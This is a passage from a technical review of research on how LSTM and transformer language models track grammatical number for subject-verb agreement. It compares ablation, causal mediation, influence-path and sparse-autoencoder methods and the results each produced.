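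| the boy openly and deliberately greets | S | 98.7% | – | 82.0% |
| the boys openly and deliberately greet | P | 99.3% | 79.2% | – |
| the boy near the car greets | SS | 99.2% | – | – |
| the boy near the cars greets | SP | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| the boys near the car greet | PS | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| the boys near the cars greet | PP | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
| Wikipedia sentences | mixed | 93.9% | 75.3% | – |

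Zeroing unit 776 seriously harmed agreement only when the subject was plural, and zeroing unit 988 only when it was singular. Lakretz and colleagues therefore called them the plural unit and the singular unit, and together the long-range number units. Neither mattered when the verb followed the subject directly or after one or two adverbs. But each mattered for its own number when "openly and deliberately" came between subject and verb. Those three words include no noun, so the damage didn't require an attractor.

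The plural unit was clearly important on the Wikipedia sentences collected by Linzen and colleagues, but ablating the singular unit, 988, had no comparable effect. An experimenter with only those sentences would probably have missed unit 988. The set mixes many structures, so ablating a unit that the model needs mainly when a plural noun follows a singular subject can cause errors in that structure without changing average accuracy much.

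These results come from zero ablation, which can make a unit that signals both singular and plural look as if it handles only one. The units' names therefore need independent support. We have to look at how an LSTM stores a value to see what the two units do in each case.

### How the gates carry number past an attractor

Each LSTM unit updates itself at every word $t$ by two equations:

$$C_t = f_t\, C_{t-1} + i_t\, \tilde{C}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(C_t).$$

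The cell state $C_t$ is the value the unit stores. The network computes a candidate value $\tilde{C}_t$, between −1 and 1, from the current word and the previous hidden vector. Three gates, each a number between 0 and 1, control how much of the previous cell state stays (the forget gate $f_t$), how much of the candidate enters (the input gate $i_t$) and how much of the new cell state passes on as $h_t$ (the output gate $o_t$).

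In "the boy near the cars", the singular unit has to record the number of "boy" and then ignore "cars". Suppose the candidate at "boy" is −0.9. With the forget gate at 0 and the input gate at 1, the unit drops its old content and stores −0.9. For the next words the gates switch to the opposite settings, 1 and 0. Even if the candidate at "cars" is +0.9, the stored value becomes

$$C_t = 1 \times (-0.9) + 0 \times 0.9 = -0.9,$$

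so the attractor leaves no trace. Just before the verb the output gate opens and the unit sends out $\tanh(-0.9) \approx -0.72$. Its weights to singular verb forms such as "greets" are negative, and a negative value times a negative weight raises their scores. Its weights to plural forms have the opposite sign.

The activity that Lakretz and colleagues recorded follows this scheme closely. The singular unit's input gate opens only for singular subjects and the plural unit's only for plural ones, and both units store number as a negative value. The one departure is that the input gate stays slightly open for one more word after the subject, perhaps because of compound nouns like "car keys", where the second noun carries the number. The two units also suppress each other. Each has positive weights to the other's input and forget gates, so an active unit's negative value pushes those gates towards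 closing.

Unit 988 stores a strong value only after singular subjects and unit 776 only after plural ones, which fits the ablation results and partly justifies their names. Another unit, 1150, plays a large part in making the gates open and close at the right words.

### Ten units that follow the latest noun

The network still gets the agreement right in "The boys greet" when either long-range unit is removed, so the number of "boys" must also reach the verb some other way. To look for it, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activity of all units except 776 and 988 when the subject appeared, then applied it unchanged to later words of SP and PS sentences. They scored the probe by the chance that it would put two random sentences, one from each class, in the right order.

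The score stayed fairly high up to the second "the" and then fell to about zero at the second noun. A score of zero means that the probe gets the order wrong every time, so it is as informative as 100%. The rest of the network still encoded number at that point, but now that of "cars", in the format it had used for "boy". Probes on units 776 and 988 alone scored high throughout.

Ten individual units in the second layer are short-range number units. Their weights to singular and plural verb forms differ in sign, as they do for the long-range units, but their activity switches as soon as a noun of the other number appears. No single unit was necessary for the easy sentences, but when Lakretz and colleagues zeroed all ten, with or without the two long-range units, accuracy on those sentences fell significantly further than it did for 1,000 random sets of the same size ($p < 0.01$ in every easy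 task).

The short-range units help explain the ablated model's errors. Without unit 776, they still signal the number of the latest noun. Accuracy drops only to 78.3% on phrases like "the boys near the cars", where that noun matches the subject in number, but to 48.0% on phrases like "the boys near the car", where it doesn't. Lakretz and colleagues noticed that even in the intact model, the long-range units nearly always held the correct number when the model got the verb wrong. They suspected interference from the short-range units but did not test it.

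### The same search in twenty Italian models

Lakretz and colleagues had confirmed their key findings in versions of the English model with other starting weights and settings. In a follow-up, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) extended the search to Italian and to another grammatical feature. They took the Italian LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues and trained 19 more on the same 80 million words of Wikipedia, changing only the random starting weights. Italian has a practical advantage over English because its verbs have separate forms for the plural, the infinitive, "I" and "you". English uses "greet" for all of these, which makes it much more frequent than "greets".

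Number information was a little less concentrated than in English. In the model of Gulordava and colleagues, zeroing the most important unit, 815, lowered PS accuracy from 94% to 75% and SP accuracy from 98% to 95%. Zeroing a single unit did not bring any of the 20 models down to chance. The researchers therefore ranked all 1,300 units of each model by how much accuracy fell when each was zeroed alone, then zeroed the top one, the top two, and so on up to the top ten. This method, which they call top-$k$ ablation, avoids testing every possible pair and triple.

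Ablating two units ($k = 2$), about 0.15% of the network, reduced average PS accuracy to chance, and every model reached chance with fewer than four units ablated. Ablating more units lowered average accuracy to around 10%, so the models chose the singular verb for plural subjects about nine times out of ten.

The top unit stored number across the attractor in 19 of the 20 models, and its gates worked as in English. In seven of these models it stored both singular and plural, one as a positive value and the other as a negative one, as unit 815 does. The rest had units that responded to only one number, like the English pair. Lower-ranked units stored number less well. In the model of Gulordava and colleagues, the second unit carried number less reliably and the third did not carry it past an attractor at all. Loss of long-range storage therefore can't fully explain the collapse to 10% at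 high $k$. The Gulordava model also contained ten short-range units.

Results for gender agreement were similar. In "il ragazzo accanto alla donna è basso" ("the boy next to the woman is short"), the adjective "basso" must agree with the masculine "ragazzo", despite the feminine noun "donna" in between. Ablating one unit sharply reduced accuracy across the 20 models. After three units were ablated, accuracy averaged 56% for masculine subjects with a feminine attractor and 52% for the reverse.

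In the Italian study, Lakretz and colleagues speculate that gates explain why a network with 1,300 units relies on only two or three for long-distance agreement. An LSTM gate acts directly on the value in one unit, so a feature with two values, such as grammatical number, is easiest to hold and release if one unit stores it. A model without such gates may well store number differently. The rarity of complex sentences in ordinary text is a less likely explanation, because a similarly sparse mechanism emerged in an LSTM trained on an artificial language with many deeply nested sentences.

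### Two subjects at the same time

If so few units carry number over a distance, the model should have trouble when it needs to carry the numbers of two subjects at once. In "the boy that the farmers near the car watch knows the daughters", the model has to remember the number of "boy" until "knows" and the number of "farmers" past "car" until "watch". The long-range units are already storing the number of "boy" when the model reaches "farmers", and the short-range units switch to singular at "car". Lakretz and colleagues predicted that the model would get the outer verb, "knows", right and the inner verb, "watch", wrong, although the outer verb is further from its subject.

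They compared four structures. In the two nested ones, a relative clause separates the main subject from its verb, with or without a phrase like "near the car" inside the clause. In the two successive ones, as in "the son says that the friend next to the boys knows", the first subject's verb comes before the second subject, so the model doesn't have to keep track of both subjects at once.

The Italian model made almost no errors on the successive sentences. In the nested ones, it did better than chance on the outer verb, and unit 815 held the main subject's number right up to that verb. The model also did better than chance on the inner verb when that verb was next to its subject, though it made many errors. When a phrase separated the inner verb from its subject and the two subjects differed in number, the model did worse than chance. It usually gave the inner verb the main subject's number,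 which was the one held in long-range storage.

Sixty-one Italian-speaking students then read sentences of the same four types, one word every half second, and reported any errors they noticed. A third of the sentences had a verb with the wrong number. Like the model, the students did worse on the inner verb than on the outer one when the two subjects differed in number. But they stayed just above chance even in the hardest condition ($p = 0.028$), and the extra phrase inside the relative clause did not make the mismatch significantly harder for them. The two tests differed slightly, since the students had to notice a wrong verb they had read, while the model had to predict the verb.

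This is good evidence about the LSTM, because an account based on ablation in simple sentences correctly predicted a failure in more complex ones, including which of the two verbs the model would get wrong. But the failure alone isn't evidence of a shortage of number units, because models without LSTM gates also fail on these sentences. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, a 2021 follow-up, tested transformers that predict each word from the preceding ones. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reviews work of this kind, in which transformers were almost perfect on the short nested sentences but dropped below chance when a three-word phrase separated the inner subject from its verb. The same review reports that a large model now does better than people on almost all the nested structures, so training on next-word prediction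 does not always lead to this limit.

### Which number wins by default?

The Italian models' 10% accuracy on PS sentences has two possible explanations. Without its long-range units, a model might default to the singular, or it might make the verb agree with the most recent noun, which is also singular in PS sentences. SP sentences can distinguish these explanations because their most recent noun is plural, so only a singular default would give the right answer. Accuracy remained higher on SP than on PS sentences in all 20 models, however many units the researchers removed. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that every model had learned to default to the singular.

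English seems at first to differ from Italian, because the intact English model does better on PS sentences (92.0%) than on SP sentences (87.2%), while the Italian model of Gulordava and colleagues does better on SP (98% against 94%). Lakretz and colleagues suggested in 2019 that the English model tends to default to the plural simply because forms like "greet" are so common.

Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, examined the same English model and found a singular default in its weights. Every gate and candidate in an LSTM adds a constant, called an intercept, to what it computes from the words. Jumelet and colleagues split each value in the network into a sum of contributions, some from a chosen word and some from the intercepts, and traced these to the scores of the verb forms to see which form each contribution favours. The table gives the share of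 sentences in which each contribution favours the correct form.

| Condition | Whole model | Subject | Gate intercepts | Subject without intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS | 99.2% | 93.0% | 99.8% | 72.7% |
| SP | 87.2% | 90.3% | 98.8% | 60.5% |
| PS | 92.0% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
| PP | 99.0% | 100% | 7.0% | 99.8% |

The intercepts favour the singular almost regardless of the sentence. A plural subject easily outweighs them and does not depend on them, but a singular subject contributes much less reliably once its interactions with the intercepts are removed. In effect, the model defaults to a singular verb unless it detects evidence for a plural one.

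Word frequency does not explain the gates' lean towards the singular, since the plural verbs in these tests occurred over five times as often in the training text as the singular ones. The output layer has its own intercepts, one per word, and these favour the plural on average. The English model thus has two opposing defaults, so both studies can be right, and an ablated model's errors will depend on which default has more influence after the ablation. The gates' singular default also fits the 2019 ablation results, in which removing the plural unit hurt the model even when both nouns were plural, but removing the singular unit did little harm when both were singular.

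The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Dividing the output of a nonlinear gate among its inputs requires a convention, and Jumelet and colleagues changed theirs after peer review. Under the earlier convention, the SP figure in the last column was 14.3% instead of 60.5%, but the overall pattern was the same.

The default varies by grammatical feature and by model. For pronouns, Jumelet and colleagues found a masculine default in the English model, and "he" was nearly four times as frequent as "she" in its training text. The Italian models showed no default gender for adjectives. *Language acquisition* (2023), which followed language models through training on English, found an early bias towards plural verbs that persisted in the harder constructions. Michaelov and Arnett found that small Pythia models initially preferred "is" to "are". The choice of verb may explain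 the difference, since plural forms like "greet" are also infinitives, while "are" is not.

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) found signs of a singular default in all three models it examined. It used activation patching, which copies internal values from a run on one sentence into a run on another. The study attributes the asymmetry to the language the models learn from rather than to their design. If that is correct, the cause must be subtler than how often each verb form occurs, at least for the English LSTM.

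### Do influence paths show more than ablation?

Ablation shows that unit 776 matters, but not how the number of "boys" gets into it or out again. Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, proposed a method for tracing the whole route, and tried it on the same English model and sentences. They measured the effect of the subject's number on

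$$q = s(\text{correct verb}) - s(\text{wrong verb}),$$

where $s$ is the score the model gives a word. Averaging the input vectors of "boy" and "boys" gives a noun that is neutral in number. The method moves in small steps from this neutral noun to the real one and records how quickly $q$ changes at each step. By the chain rule of calculus, the rate of change is a sum over all paths through the network:

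$$\frac{\partial q}{\partial x} = \sum_{\text{paths } p}\;\prod_{(a \to b)\,\in\, p} \frac{\partial b}{\partial a}.$$

Here $x$ is the subject's input vector and each factor is the effect of one component on the next, so every path has its own share of the influence.

For sentences like "the boys near the car greet", the LSTM has 6,946 paths at the level of whole gates, and the same path ranked first in every condition. It runs through the candidate values of the first and second layers, then stays in the second layer's cell state until the verb. This is the storage route that Lakretz and colleagues had described. It accounted for about 10% of the positive influence for singular subjects and 5% for plural ones, a large share for one path among thousands, though most of the influence came through other paths. The attractor pushes the verb in the opposite direction through a matching path of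 its own, without weakening the path from the subject.

Of the 650 units in the second layer's cell state, the two that ablation had found consistently had the most influence. But Lu and colleagues disagreed with the earlier study about what these units do. By their measure, both units are influential for singular and plural subjects, including when the verb directly follows the subject. They suspected that setting the units to zero had hidden this, because zero may not be a neutral value for the network.

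The two sets of results are easier to reconcile than this suggests, because the studies compare units with different reference values. A unit might be 0 after a singular subject, −1 after a plural one and −0.5 after the artificial neutral noun. Zeroing it changes nothing for singular subjects. Compared with the neutral noun, however, a singular subject moves the unit by +0.5 and a plural one by −0.5, so both have influence through it. A unit that stores only one grammatical number can therefore appear to matter only for that number in the first study but for both in the second.

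The two units' influence in short sentences is also consistent with the ablation results, since other units may be enough to get the verb right without them. Lu and colleagues make the stronger claim that these two units are the only important ones for short sentences, which is hard to reconcile with the damage from zeroing the ten short-range units. Their ranking scores units one at a time, so it could easily miss a group whose members each contribute a little.

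To check whether the model needs the main path, Lu and colleagues had to intervene in the model. They fixed selected components at their average values (mean ablation) and measured agreement accuracy on the sentences with a prepositional phrase.

| Intervention | SP | PS | Average of all four conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 80% | 87% |
| Remove the subject's main path | 36% | 24% | 51% |
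| Remove the attractor's main path | 94% | 92% | 93% |
| Keep only the subject's main path | 75% | 69% | 70% |

Their accuracies for the intact model are lower than those of Lakretz and colleagues, so only figures within the table can be safely compared. When the subject's path was removed, the verb mostly agreed with the attractor, and accuracy on both SP and PS fell well below 50%. Removing the attractor's path made the model more accurate than the intact model, which is strong evidence that the attractor causes many of its errors. However, the intervention fixed the candidate values of entire layers at the subject or at the attractor, so it removed much more information about those nouns than their number.

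## Does agreement in transformers depend on identifiable units?

Lakretz and colleagues suspected that gates explain why an LSTM stores number in so few units. A transformer has no such memory gates. Its layers multiply the hidden vector by weight matrices that can combine all the units, so it can encode number along any direction, and there is no obvious reason for it to use a single dedicated unit. Researchers have still looked for agreement units in transformers, first by swapping units' values between sentences and later by zeroing them.

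### Swapping the value of one unit

*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson et al., 2021) uses causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Here the cause is whether the subject is singular or plural, the outcome is the choice of verb form, and the intermediate variable is one unit.

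For a sentence beginning $u$ and a verb $v$, they compute the ratio

$$y(u,v) = \frac{P(\text{wrong form of } v \mid u)}{P(\text{correct form of } v \mid u)},$$

which is below 1 if the model gets the agreement right. They then change the subject to the other number, which turns $u$ into $u'$, and compute the same ratio with the same two verb forms in the same places. The average relative change is the total effect:

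$$\text{TE} = \mathbb{E}_{u,v}\left[\frac{y(u',v)}{y(u,v)} - 1\right].$$

For the indirect effect of a unit $z$, the sentence stays as it was, and only $z$ takes the value it would have had with the other subject:

$$\text{NIE}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{u,v}\left[\frac{y_{z \leftarrow z(u')}(u,v)}{y(u,v)} - 1\right].$$

Suppose that after "the key" a model gives "is" a probability of 0.20 and "are" 0.02, so $y = 0.1$. After "the keys" it gives "is" 0.01 and "are" 0.20, so $y = 20$ and the total effect is 199. If we run "the key" again but set one unit to its value from "the keys", the probabilities become 0.16 and 0.04. The ratio is now 0.25, so the unit's indirect effect is 1.5. Changing the unit shifts the odds towards the plural, but "is" is still more likely. If a second unit independently multiplies the ratio by 2.5 as well, the two together have an effect of 5.25, which is more than the sum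 of their separate effects, 3.

The N in NIE stands for "natural", because the unit takes a value it has in a real sentence instead of being set to zero. This effectively reverses a single unit. It tests whether the unit affects the verb, but can't show that the model fails without the unit.

### Two patterns across the layers

Finlayson and colleagues applied this to five sizes of GPT-2, from 6 to 48 layers, and to Transformer-XL and XLNet. They extended the templates of Lakretz and colleagues with relative clauses and drew 300 sentence beginnings for each structure.

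When the verb came right after its subject, GPT-2's total effects were between 1,000 and 5,000, compared with nearly zero for the same network with random weights. If singular and plural subjects contributed equally, an effect of 1,000 would mean odds of about 32 to 1 for the correct form after each. Larger models did not have larger total effects. Adverbs between subject and verb increased the effect, and attractor phrases reduced it. In GPT-2 Medium, the odds of the correct form were higher for plural subjects than for singular ones in every structure, whether the attractor was singular or plural. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the model defaults to the plural, though they again used verbs such as "confuse", whose plural form is also the infinitive.

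Finlayson and colleagues looked at the 5% of units with the largest indirect effects in each layer to see where these effects arise. In GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, the effects rose steadily towards the top layer when subject and verb were adjacent. When anything separated the two, even a single adverb, the effects peaked at the input and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. XLNet showed this second pattern in all structures. They concluded that GPT-2 and Transformer-XL probably have two mechanisms for agreement, one of them active only when subject and verb are adjacent.

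The patterns could also result from where each model makes its prediction. GPT-2 computes the next word from the top-layer vector of the last word so far. If "keys" is that last word, swapping a unit in its top-layer vector changes the prediction directly. If "keys" comes earlier, its vector can affect the verb only through attention in a higher layer, and there is no layer above the top one. So if the swap happens at the subject's position, its effect at the top layer must be zero whenever a word intervenes, however the model computes agreement. This explanation would also fit XLNet, because it predicts each word at that word's own position. But BERT does too, and a follow-up study found two patterns in BERT as well, so the position of the prediction can't fully explain them.

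Larger GPT-2 models had smaller peak effects, and their peaks extended over more layers. The same units tended to matter in similar structures. In layer 21 of 24 in GPT-2 Medium, the overlap between the top units for each pair of structures roughly matched a similarity score based on linguistic features, such as whether the structures contain a relative clause. However, Finlayson and colleagues selected layer 21 because it matched best.

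Their attempt to do the same for attention heads shows why replacement values matter. In GPT-2 Small, replacing the heads' values with those from sentences with the opposite grammatical number gave no consistent results across structures. Zeroing the heads gave consistent results, but the strongest effect came from a head in the lowest layer that always attends to the second word of the sentence, whatever that word is. The zeroing results therefore probably reflect, at least partly, the positions of words in these templates.

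### How many units does it take?

In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) repeated the analysis in English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish. They studied multilingual BERT (mBERT), a separate BERT-type model for each language, and XGLM, which predicts the next word in many languages. They found both layer patterns in BERT.

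They also ranked all units by their individual indirect effects and swapped the top 0.5% or 1% together, then kept adding the next batch until they had swapped every unit. Swapping every unit gives the total effect. The table gives two results for English sentences with adjacent subject and verb.

| Model | Predicts | Units needed to match the total effect | Units swapped when the effect is largest |
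|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | a gap | 1.0% | 5.8% |
| mBERT | a gap | 1.0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-2 | the next word | 17.5% | 25.0% |
| XGLM | the next word | 4.5% | 16.5% |

The middle column doesn't show that 1% of BERT's units produce the whole effect. One percent was the size of a single batch in BERT, so no smaller figure was possible. More importantly, the total effect is what remains after the units have partly cancelled each other out. In mBERT it was close to zero for these sentences, while the best subset of units reached an effect of about 340. Mueller and colleagues attribute this to many units that each weakly favour the wrong verb form, perhaps because they specialise in something else. They infer that tests of a model's output understate how sensitive its units are to agreement.

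That inference needs caution, because a vector with some units from "the key" and the rest from "the keys" is off-distribution, so the huge effect might not reflect anything the model does in normal use.

In XGLM, the effect clearly depended on the distance between subject and verb. When they were adjacent, the effect peaked with a minority of the units and declined as more were added. When a relative clause separated them, nearly every added batch of units increased the effect, which suggests that most of the network contributes a little.

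Mueller and colleagues helped establish what the top units respond to by running the same analysis on common word pairs like "coaxial cable" and plausible descriptions like "red apple". In English, the top 30 units for agreement had almost no overlap with the top 30 for either type of phrase, but the top units for different agreement structures overlapped considerably. Overlap across languages was low. It was above chance for all structures in XGLM, but for only a few in mBERT.

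### Zeroing the units that respond to errors

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent ablation study. It adapts a method from neuroscience, where researchers find brain regions that process faces by comparing responses to faces and to other objects. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared responses to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in seven transformers with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. The sentences came from BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 English grammatical phenomena. The two sentences in each pair differ minimally, and only one is grammatical.

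For each phenomenon, the procedure was as follows.

1. Run 500 of the pairs through the model and record every unit of the residual stream, after every layer, at the last token of the sentence.
2. Take the absolute value of each unit, so that −3 counts the same as +3.
3. Compare these sizes between the grammatical and the ungrammatical sentences with a $t$-test, and select the 1% of units with the highest scores.
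4. Set the selected units to zero and measure accuracy on the other 500 pairs.

Accuracy here is the share of pairs in which the model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. One percent of units is between 675 and 1,310, depending on the model, counting each position in the vector once per layer.

Accuracy dropped by an average of 7.61 percentage points across models and phenomena, compared with 1.68 for the random control, but the size of the drop differed greatly between models.

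| Model | Parameters | Average drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 1.5 billion | 4.13 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 billion | 3.92 |
| Falcon3-3B | 3.2 billion | 5.28 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 5.54 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4.3 billion | 20.91 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 6.9 billion | 0.76 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.2 billion | 12.72 |

Without Gemma and Mistral, the average drop is only 3.9 points. In DeepSeek, the effects were inconsistent across phenomena, so there is little evidence that its selected units matter. These figures cover all 67 phenomena. Kryvosheieva and colleagues plot the drop for each phenomenon but give no separate number for subject-verb agreement, so the 7.61 points do not measure the effect on agreement alone.

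The advantage over random units depends a good deal on how many units are removed and what replaces them.

| Ablation | Selected units | Random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, 0.5% of units | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| Zero, 1% of units | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| Zero, 5% of units | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |
| Mean, 1% of units | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

At 5%, removing random units does almost as much harm as removing the selected ones. The "mean" in the last row is also unusual because it is a single average over all units in all layers, rather than each unit's own average. In five of the models this average is practically zero, so for them the last row repeats the zero ablation and isn't an independent check. The extra harm from random units must come mostly from the other two models, GPT2-XL and Gemma, where the shared average is probably an unnatural value for many units.

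### Does this selection find units that carry number?

A model that has to choose between "is" and "are" needs the subject's number before the verb appears. Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected units by their values at the end of the sentence, after the right or wrong verb has occurred. Two imaginary units illustrate the difference this makes. The number unit is +1 after a plural subject and −1 after a singular one. The match unit is 2 if subject and verb match and 0 if they don't.

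| Sentence | Grammatical | Number unit | Absolute value | Match unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the key is | yes | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| the keys are | yes | +1 | 1 | 2 |
| the key are | no | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| the keys is | no | +1 | 1 | 0 |

The number unit contains exactly what the model needs to choose the verb, but its average size is 1 in both kinds of sentence, so the $t$-test doesn't detect it. The match unit differs as much as possible between the two kinds, although it doesn't encode whether the subject is singular or plural. The test would also miss a unit that stores only one grammatical number, like those in the English LSTM, whenever the two sentences of a pair share their subject.

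Zeroing the selected units lowered accuracy in most of the models, so the units contribute to performance on the benchmark, but not necessarily by helping to choose the verb. The benchmark compares the probabilities of whole sentences, including the words after the verb. If a model normally assigns those words a lower probability after an agreement error, removing the units that respond to the error would reduce accuracy even if the model's preference for "is" or "are" stayed the same. Comparing only the two verb forms, as Linzen and colleagues did in 2016, would show whether the units affect the choice of verb.

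Older work gives more general reasons not to equate a unit's response with its importance. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that a unit's class selectivity (how strongly it distinguishes one class of inputs from the others) poorly predicted its importance for the task. Their networks classified images, so the result doesn't transfer directly to grammar. For language models, Mueller and colleagues cite Antverg and Belinkov's *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) for the warning that probes may pick out units whose information the model does not use.

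The BLiMP results hint at the same problem. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated the selection on separate halves of the sentences, between 63% and 95% of the selected units were the same, compared with 1% by chance. But phenomena with more stable units did not show significantly larger drops in accuracy. Units can evidently respond reliably to a phenomenon without contributing much to the model's accuracy on it.

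### Do different kinds of agreement share units?

Kryvosheieva and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether related phenomena involve the same units. Besides subject-verb agreement, BLiMP tests agreement between determiners and nouns ("these keys") and between pronouns such as "herself" and the nouns they refer to (anaphor agreement). The published version of the study, from July 2026, gives the average overlap in selected units between pairs of phenomena.

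| Type of agreement | With phenomena of the same type | With other types of agreement | With phenomena other than agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner-noun | 68.91% | 22.05% | 8.23% |
| Subject-verb | 40.29% | 23.17% | 6.78% |
| Anaphor | 23.10% | 15.26% | 5.72% |

Different types of agreement share well over the 1% of top units expected by chance, and about three times as many as they share with other grammatical phenomena. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a real category inside these models. They found no general grammar units, since no unit was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena.

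One of their controls slightly weakens the conclusion. They replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but not the grammar. They then selected the units that responded to the replacement. These overlapped with the agreement units by 13.33%, which is less than the overlap between types of agreement but about twice the overlap with other grammatical phenomena. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to any unexpected word.

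Kumon and Yanaka, in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), object that the study doesn't verify whether the units it identifies affect the model's behaviour. The objection overlooks the study's ablations, but it is a fair criticism of the claim that different kinds of agreement share units. One could test that claim by zeroing the units selected for determiner-noun agreement and checking whether subject-verb agreement suffers. Kryvosheieva and colleagues themselves call their analyses primarily correlational and say that the importance of the shared units still needs causal tests.

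The same caution applies to their results across languages. In Gemma, the units selected for subject-verb agreement overlapped by 71.84% between Serbo-Croatian and Czech and not at all between Tamil and Breton. Over 57 languages, pairs with more similar syntax tended to share more units (a rank correlation of 0.46). Mueller and colleagues had also found some sharing in XGLM, using a method that selects units by their effect on the verb. Their finding makes it more likely that multilingual models use at least some of the same units for agreement in different languages.

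### Better controls and changes during training

A random control matches the number of ablated units but not the overall damage. If the selected units matter for everything, ablating them will harm grammar more than ablating random units, even if they have no special connection to grammar. To address this, Kong et al., in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (2026), ablated a small set of neurons inside the layers, but only where the value entering a neuron's activation function was negative. They compared this with a control ablation that had a similar effect on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text overall. Ablating the chosen neurons did more harm to grammar, while the control did more harm on tests unrelated to grammar. General damage can't produce both results. The study tested grammar as a whole, so it doesn't show whether these neurons carry the subject's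 number.

The ablation also became more harmful during training, as this group of neurons emerged and stabilised. Duan and colleagues (2025) had followed a similar development by scoring how much more strongly a unit distinguishes grammatical from ungrammatical sentences for one phenomenon than for others. According to Kryvosheieva and colleagues, ablating the high-scoring units raised perplexity on grammatical sentences. The units therefore matter for prediction, but perplexity can rise without the model preferring the wrong verb form. The score also selects units by their response to errors, so it could miss a unit that encodes only number, for the same reason as before.

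### Learned features instead of units

All these searches assume that single units are the right things to remove. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that their method might overlook structure in subspaces that don't line up with units. One alternative is to let a second network find the directions. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild each hidden vector as a sum of a few directions out of a large dictionary:

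$$\mathbf{h} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i, \qquad f_i \ge 0.$$

Here $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant vector, each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the learned direction for one feature, and $f_i$ measures how active that feature is. Training penalises activity, so most of the $f_i$ are zero for any given word. To ablate a feature, an experimenter subtracts $f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$ from the vector.

In the two-unit model used earlier, the vector $(3, 1)$ is the sum of $(4.33, 0)$, which comes from the plural subject, and $(-1.33, 1)$, which comes from an unrelated property. Zeroing the first unit removes the plural contribution, but it also removes the $-1.33$ that belongs to the unrelated property. If an autoencoder had learned the two contributions as separate features, subtracting the plural feature would leave $(-1.33, 1)$, the same result as LEACE but without any labels for number. Because features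 can't be negative, singular subjects would have their own feature, and removing number completely would mean ablating both.

An autoencoder may not isolate grammatical number cleanly. It may split number across many features, such as one for plural animals and another for plural tools, and its reconstruction error may also contain number information. LEACE comes with a proof about linear probes, but researchers have to test a learned feature's label experimentally.

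Marks and colleagues (2024) used learned features to build "sparse feature circuits" and tested the method on subject-verb agreement, among other tasks. A circuit here is a small set of features and the connections between them that is meant to account for a particular behaviour. It can show more than a list of important units because it also traces how a feature of the subject affects later features and finally the verb.

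### Are transformers less concentrated than LSTMs?

The raw numbers suggest a large difference, but each study ranked the units in its own way and measured something different.

| Study | Model | Units ranked by | Units changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakretz and colleagues (2019) | English LSTM | damage when zeroed | 1 of 1,300 (0.08%) | PS accuracy falls from 92% to 48% |
| Lakretz and colleagues (2020) | 20 Italian LSTMs | damage when zeroed | 2 of 1,300 (0.15%) | average PS accuracy falls to chance |
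| Mueller and colleagues | XGLM, English | shift in verb odds when swapped | 16.5% | largest shift in verb odds, adjacent subject and verb |
| Kryvosheieva and colleagues | seven transformers | response to errors | 1% | average accuracy on 67 phenomena falls by 7.61 points |

The LSTM studies selected units by how much ablating them damaged agreement, which favours finding a large effect from few units. Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected units by their responses, and may have left out those that matter most for the verb. Their small average drop is therefore weak evidence that agreement in transformers is spread out. The swapping experiments are better evidence because they ranked units by their effect on the verb, and the effect still kept growing over thousands of units.

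The difference between the LSTMs and XGLM is clearest when the subject and verb are far apart. In the LSTMs, carrying number past an attractor depended on very few units, while short-distance agreement survived the loss of any single unit. XGLM showed the opposite pattern, with the effect more concentrated when subject and verb were adjacent and spread over most of the network when a relative clause separated them. A plausible reason is that a transformer doesn't have to carry grammatical number forward word by word, since attention can retrieve it from the subject's position when the model predicts the verb.

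A direct comparison would apply the Italian study's top-$k$ ablation to a transformer, with the same SP and PS conditions. Even if no small group of units proved necessary, the transformer could still encode grammatical number along a single direction that involves hundreds of units.

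## Do models choose the verb from a linear encoding of number?

Experimenters can test whether a model chooses the verb from a linear encoding of number by changing hidden vectors along a probe's weight vector and checking whether the verb changes. The survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses for such tests, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that recent studies use them to validate probe directions. Studies of agreement used this approach as early as 2018.

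### Correcting an LSTM at the subject

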